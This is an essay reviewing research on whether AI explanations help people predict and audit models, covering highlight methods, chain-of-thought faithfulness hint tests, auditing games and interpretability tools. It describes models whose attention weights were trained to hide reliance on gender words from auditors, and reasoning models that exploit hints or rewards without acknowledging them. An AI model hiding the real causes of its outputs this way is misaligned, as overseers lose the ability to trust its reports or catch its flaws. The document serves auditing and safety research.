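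For each review, participants guessed the model's prediction and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that prediction. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but not what the review said about the stay. The model's confidence updated as they typed, as did the highlights that some participants saw in the 20 training reviews. After every two training reviews, participants got a test review without highlights, for a total of ten.

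No explanation made people significantly better at guessing. Their accuracy ranged from 53% to 61%, where chance is 50%. Even seeing the true word weights of a simple linear classifier didn't help people predict its output.

The editing task did separate the explanations. The table shows how often participants got BERT to change its prediction.

| Explanation shown in training | Flipped in training | Flipped in the test |
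|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear imitator | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Word weights plus cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Highlights from integrated gradients helped participants while they were visible, but not after they were removed. LIME didn't help at any point. The best explanations came from a linear model that the group had trained to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It gives each word one fixed weight, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. Participants who saw only these weights as highlights improved in the test, but the improvement fell short of the usual standard of significance (p < 0.1). The improvement was clearly significant for participants who also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

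Arora and colleagues ran the same experiment with the linear classifier as the model to be fooled. Participants who saw its true word weights in training reduced its confidence in the test by about three points more than the control group did. This difference is significant at p < 0.05 according to the paper's text, but only at p < 0.1 according to its table of estimates, which gives a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0. That interval includes zero, so the weaker claim is safer.

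### Useful without being faithful

The most useful explanation of BERT thus came from a much simpler model that imitates it. The imitator's weights describe a pattern in BERT's outputs, which was enough for someone who wanted to change those outputs. They can't describe how BERT reaches a decision, because the imitator ignores word order and has none of BERT's layers.

The imitator's advantage more likely comes from using the same weights for every review than from ignoring the model's internals, since LIME also works only from a model's outputs and did worst. With fixed weights, what a participant learns from one review carries over to the next, whereas LIME and integrated gradients describe one review at a time. The group with cue words also received more information than the others. The study doesn't separate these possibilities or compare the imitator with an equally general explanation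 drawn from BERT's internals, so it doesn't show that looking inside a model is useless.

Kim and colleagues found an even sharper split in a document-matching study of 271 people. Participants read a short summary and had three minutes to decide which of three news articles it came from. A language model supplied a similarity score for each article. On the hard questions, all three articles covered a similar topic, and the one with the highest score was correct only a third of the time, the same as picking at random.

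People got 46.6% of the hard questions right without highlights and 35.2% with highlights from SHAP, a popular attribution method that showed which words raised or lowered the similarity score. Highlighting sentences picked by an automatic summariser was about as harmful, at 36.7%. People did best, at 58.6%, with a method the group designed for the task, which highlighted the sentences in each article that were most similar to each sentence of the summary. They also answered each question about nine seconds faster than people without highlights.

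One summary was about a volcanic eruption in Chile, and the detail that identified the right article was that river levels had risen. SHAP's highlights didn't make that detail stand out, but the task-specific ones did. The task-specific highlights mark the passages a person needs to check, without explaining why the model gave an article its score.

SHAP's poor results make sense even if its highlights were perfectly faithful. When a model is wrong two times out of three, an accurate account of what it responded to draws people's attention to the wrong things. Presentation may also have contributed, since the SHAP group was the most likely to complain of too many highlights. Most participants in every group said the highlights had helped, including the two groups that did worse than participants who saw none, so a developer who relied on user feedback would have kept both harmful methods.

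### Explanations in words

Researchers have begun to apply the same tests to explanations that chatbots write in sentences. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave three small language models questions about Wikipedia passages. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to different questions about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the original answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 points. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word had almost no effect. Reasons that the models gave after answering added only 3 to 4 points.

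Much of this gain comes from facts about the passage rather than information about the model being explained. The instructions to GPT-5-mini didn't include the passage, so an explanation that quotes or summarises it helps with any question about it. Hong and Roth checked this by swapping explanations between models. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points, and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which model produced the reasoning.

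They also ran a version of Pruthi's test, in which a student trains with explanations and is then tested without them. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved results. The benefit of naming influential sentences did not reliably last once the explanations were removed, as one would expect if GPT-5-mini had mostly been using those sentences to learn about the passage.

Explanations helped human predictors only slightly. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter.

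Training a model to explain itself better may not solve this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour and mistakes, using five other language models to predict that behaviour. The models' ordinary explanations did not help the predictors. After training, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and those claims were often wrong.

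## Do these findings matter for auditing and safety work on today's models?

The models that misled Pruthi's three student readers were small classifiers that chose between "surgeon" and "physician". Safety researchers now study language models that hold conversations, write code and explain their own outputs in fluent sentences. It is mostly other people who have asked whether the same lessons apply to these models.

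### What Pruthi has said

In the attention paper, Pruthi and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use doctored attention weights to mislead a regulator. They are concerned about discrimination, for example by software that filters job applications. They don't discuss AI systems that deceive people or escape human control.

Pruthi seems to have said very little in public about AI safety in that wider sense. Pruthi's 2023 talk was to end with thoughts on large language models and the rationales they generate, but the abstract doesn't include those thoughts. UW iSchool's *RAISE Seminar* (2024) announces a later talk that moves from explanations to broader testing of models, such as whether chatbots challenge false assumptions in a question. The fellowship is for the work on how well models represent different countries, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Danish Pruthi*. The dblp bibliography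 page *Danish Pruthi* lists 2025 papers on subjects like watermarking and plagiarism in AI-generated research, but none on whether to believe a model's stated reasons.

Others do connect misleading explanations with safety. In the lecture slides *When Explanations Lie*, Atanasova, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, argues that deception by an AI system will be hard to catch if its explanations are deceptive too. One slide describes a hypothetical model that rates a loan application as high risk. The model's explanation cites a low credit score and high debts, but the real reason is the applicant's ZIP code. The gender classifier has the same problem, but here the explanation is in words.

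### Does the written reasoning mention the real reason?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning leaves out something important, researchers ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C when it isn't. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

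The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

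The result depended on the hint and on who judged the reasoning. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
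| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The figures on the right come from a program that searches the reasoning for telltale phrases and, if it finds none, passes the reasoning to a panel of three language models. It counts any reference to what the professor believes as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 had to determine whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Presumably many models mentioned the professor but gave other reasons for the answer.

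Changing the judge moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place (68.3%) to first (98.9%). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous definition of acknowledgement. We can learn little about how honest a model's reasoning is from a single percentage on a test like this, much as Hsia and colleagues found that we can learn little about an explanation from its comprehensiveness score.

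Identifying which answers the hint changed is also somewhat noisy. With four options, a model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason will pick the hinted one about a third of the time, even though the hint had no influence for it to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026), a paper from October, reduces this noise by using open-ended questions and keeping only those that the model answers correctly without the hint.

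Even so, the studies support the attention paper's main point, that an explanation can look sensible while omitting what decided the outcome. They go further in one way, because Pruthi's group had to penalise its models for attending to gender words, whereas nobody trained these models to conceal hints. Young also describes how, in Anthropic's study, reinforcement learning (training by reward) made models exploit hints more often, yet the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. That fits the group's argument that one can't rely on an explanation without knowing what the model was trained to do.

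The comparison with highlights is weaker when a model needs to write in order to reach its answer. LIME computes its highlights after the prediction, so they play no part in it, but a model reads its own reasoning as it writes. Being part of the computation isn't enough to make an explanation trustworthy, since attention weights are part of it too and Pruthi's group still made them misleading. But a model that can't do a long calculation without writing down the steps has to write something useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing any steps, so the hint test is probably close to the worst case for faithfulness. The same paper cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

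An auditor who can read a model's reasoning is also much better informed than someone who sees only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that 55.4% of cases had an acknowledgement in the reasoning alone.

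Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025 and Young's models from early 2026 at the latest, so none of these rates was measured on the strongest models available now.

### Can a reader predict answers to altered questions?

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output on altered versions of the same input. Hong and Roth's studies come close to testing this, and their results for language models' own explanations were mixed.

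Training can make explanations more trustworthy, though perhaps only on the kind of test used in training. *Would this change your answer?* describes a training method from Hase and Potts (2026) that raised scores by 35 points when the researchers had planted a hint, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Planted hints are convenient because the researcher knows in advance what should appear in the explanation, which is usually unknown.

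The paper therefore starts from behaviour that researchers did not plant. The team, mostly at Anthropic, samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations. One language model flags odd behaviour in the responses, then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. A separate judge reviews the evidence.

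In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. The original names had apparently led the model to describe what such a function ought to do rather than what the code did.

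The team used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models got better at this on new cases, including cases with planted hints, which they had not seen in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

Both this work and Pruthi's judge an explanation by the predictions it makes possible, which seems the right approach when nobody can check the true cause. But they test different kinds of knowledge. Pruthi's student doesn't have the explanations during the test, so it must learn something general about the teacher beforehand. Here the predictor sees one response and judges an edit to the prompt that produced it. It could be right about the parameter names in this script and still be unable to predict where else Gemma will make the same mistake.

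### Do tools that read a model's internals help?

Some researchers try to bypass a model's account of itself and read its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They often evaluate their tools with auditing games. In a typical game, researchers train a model to have a secret objective or some other hidden flaw, and measure whether an auditor finds it more often with the tool than without. Marks and colleagues used such a game in 2025. *Would this change your answer?* reports that several tools have clearly helped in games of this kind, then tests three of them on naturally occurring behaviour:

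- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a claim such as "renaming the parameters would change this behaviour", and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The false claims were plausible because an investigator had considered each of those edits worth trying. For both models under study, the predictor did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. Replacing the predictor with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 work overnight on improving the prompts and settings.

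The predictor used the tools' output, which sometimes revealed something useful, such as a memorised association, but misled it often enough to cancel the benefit. Similarly, people in the document-matching study did worse with SHAP's highlights than with none. The natural-language autoencoder usually described both what the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but it explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

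This supports the group's insistence on testing explanations on a specific task and comparing the results with those of people or models without the explanation. It also shows that results can depend heavily on the task, since the same kinds of tools had looked good in the games. Planting a flaw with narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations, although the paper doesn't establish that this explains the difference.

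These tools may still be useful to auditors. The predictor was given a specific claim to check, whereas an auditor in an auditing game has to work out what to look for, and a tool might help a lot with that even if it doesn't help with checking. A real auditor would also have no reason to be limited to reading activations, as the predictor was. The researchers ruled out editing the prompt or altering the activations because either could simply reveal the right answer.

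### Knowing every step

The missing links between cause and effect recall an argument from Pruthi's later work, *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026). The paper discusses research on whether AI models contain "world models", meaning internal representations of objects, their states and the rules by which they change. For instance, researchers found that a program trained on the board game Othello represented the position on the board. Gupta and Pruthi think such findings are not enough to show human-like understanding, although some researchers take them as evidence of it.

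Their clearest example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641, one particular domino never falls. Tracing the dominoes shows that it stayed up because none of its neighbours fell, and that none of theirs fell either. Each step is correct, but the explanation a person wants is that 641 is prime. They make a similar point about mathematics, where a person can check each line of a proof without seeing why the lines come in that order.

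One could reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a state may contain any idea, no failure of understanding could count against the theory. They say they are not claiming that AI models cannot understand the world.

They discuss what a model understands rather than how well people understand the model, and they don't mention auditing. But the domino example is relevant to what an auditor should ask for. A complete record of a network's activations would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to say what the network is for.

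Someone who tracked every domino could predict the machine's output without understanding it, but I think Pruthi's own teacher-student test largely survives this objection, at least for machines too big to simulate by hand. A student who has learned that the machine looks for primes can immediately predict its output for 642, which memorising the dominoes that fell for 641 would not allow.

### Explanations as leads

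The best argument for using explanations anyway is that an auditor doesn't have to believe them. An explanation can suggest an experiment that tests whether it is right. The claim about Gemma's parameter names became credible when renaming the parameters nearly eliminated the mistake, and it would have been just as credible if the idea had come from a bad explanation or a lucky guess. A full investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars. *Would this change your answer?* concedes that doing well on its prediction test has no practical value in itself, since anyone with access to the model could run the edit and see the result.

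The same approach would probably have exposed Pruthi's deceptive classifiers. Swapping "she" and "he" should reverse most of the answers from the classifier that sorted biographies by their pronouns, whatever its attention weights. The swapped text is also an ordinary biography, so a detector like the one Hsia and colleagues built to recognise fragments would have little basis for flagging it.

Auditors benefit here from being able to run the model on inputs they choose. Seeing more of its internals may not be enough. BERT has 12 attention heads in each layer, and Pruthi and colleagues expected that a careful auditor might check each head instead of the average. They therefore trained a version to keep attention on gender words low in every head. The highest attention on those words in any head fell from 99.7% to under 0.001%, while accuracy on the surgeon task went from 97.2% to 97.1%.

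Experiments also have limits. Somebody has to think of swapping the pronouns, and highlights that leave the pronouns out won't help them think of it. An edit may also change several things at once, or the behaviour may be so unstable that any rewording would alter it, which is why the Anthropic team filtered out such cases. The team still expects many of its investigators' explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, and treats only the measured effects of the edits as established.

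An auditor who sees only highlights chosen by the developer can do none of this. But outsiders can sometimes test how a system behaves without the company's cooperation. Pruthi co-wrote an example with Shukla, Chong and colleagues, an audit of hate-speech moderation on the streaming platform Twitch that dblp lists under 2025. Its title, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, describes both blocking speech that should be allowed and allowing speech that should be blocked. Auditors can find such errors from outside without relying on the company's explanation of its system, but they need further experiments to find the causes.
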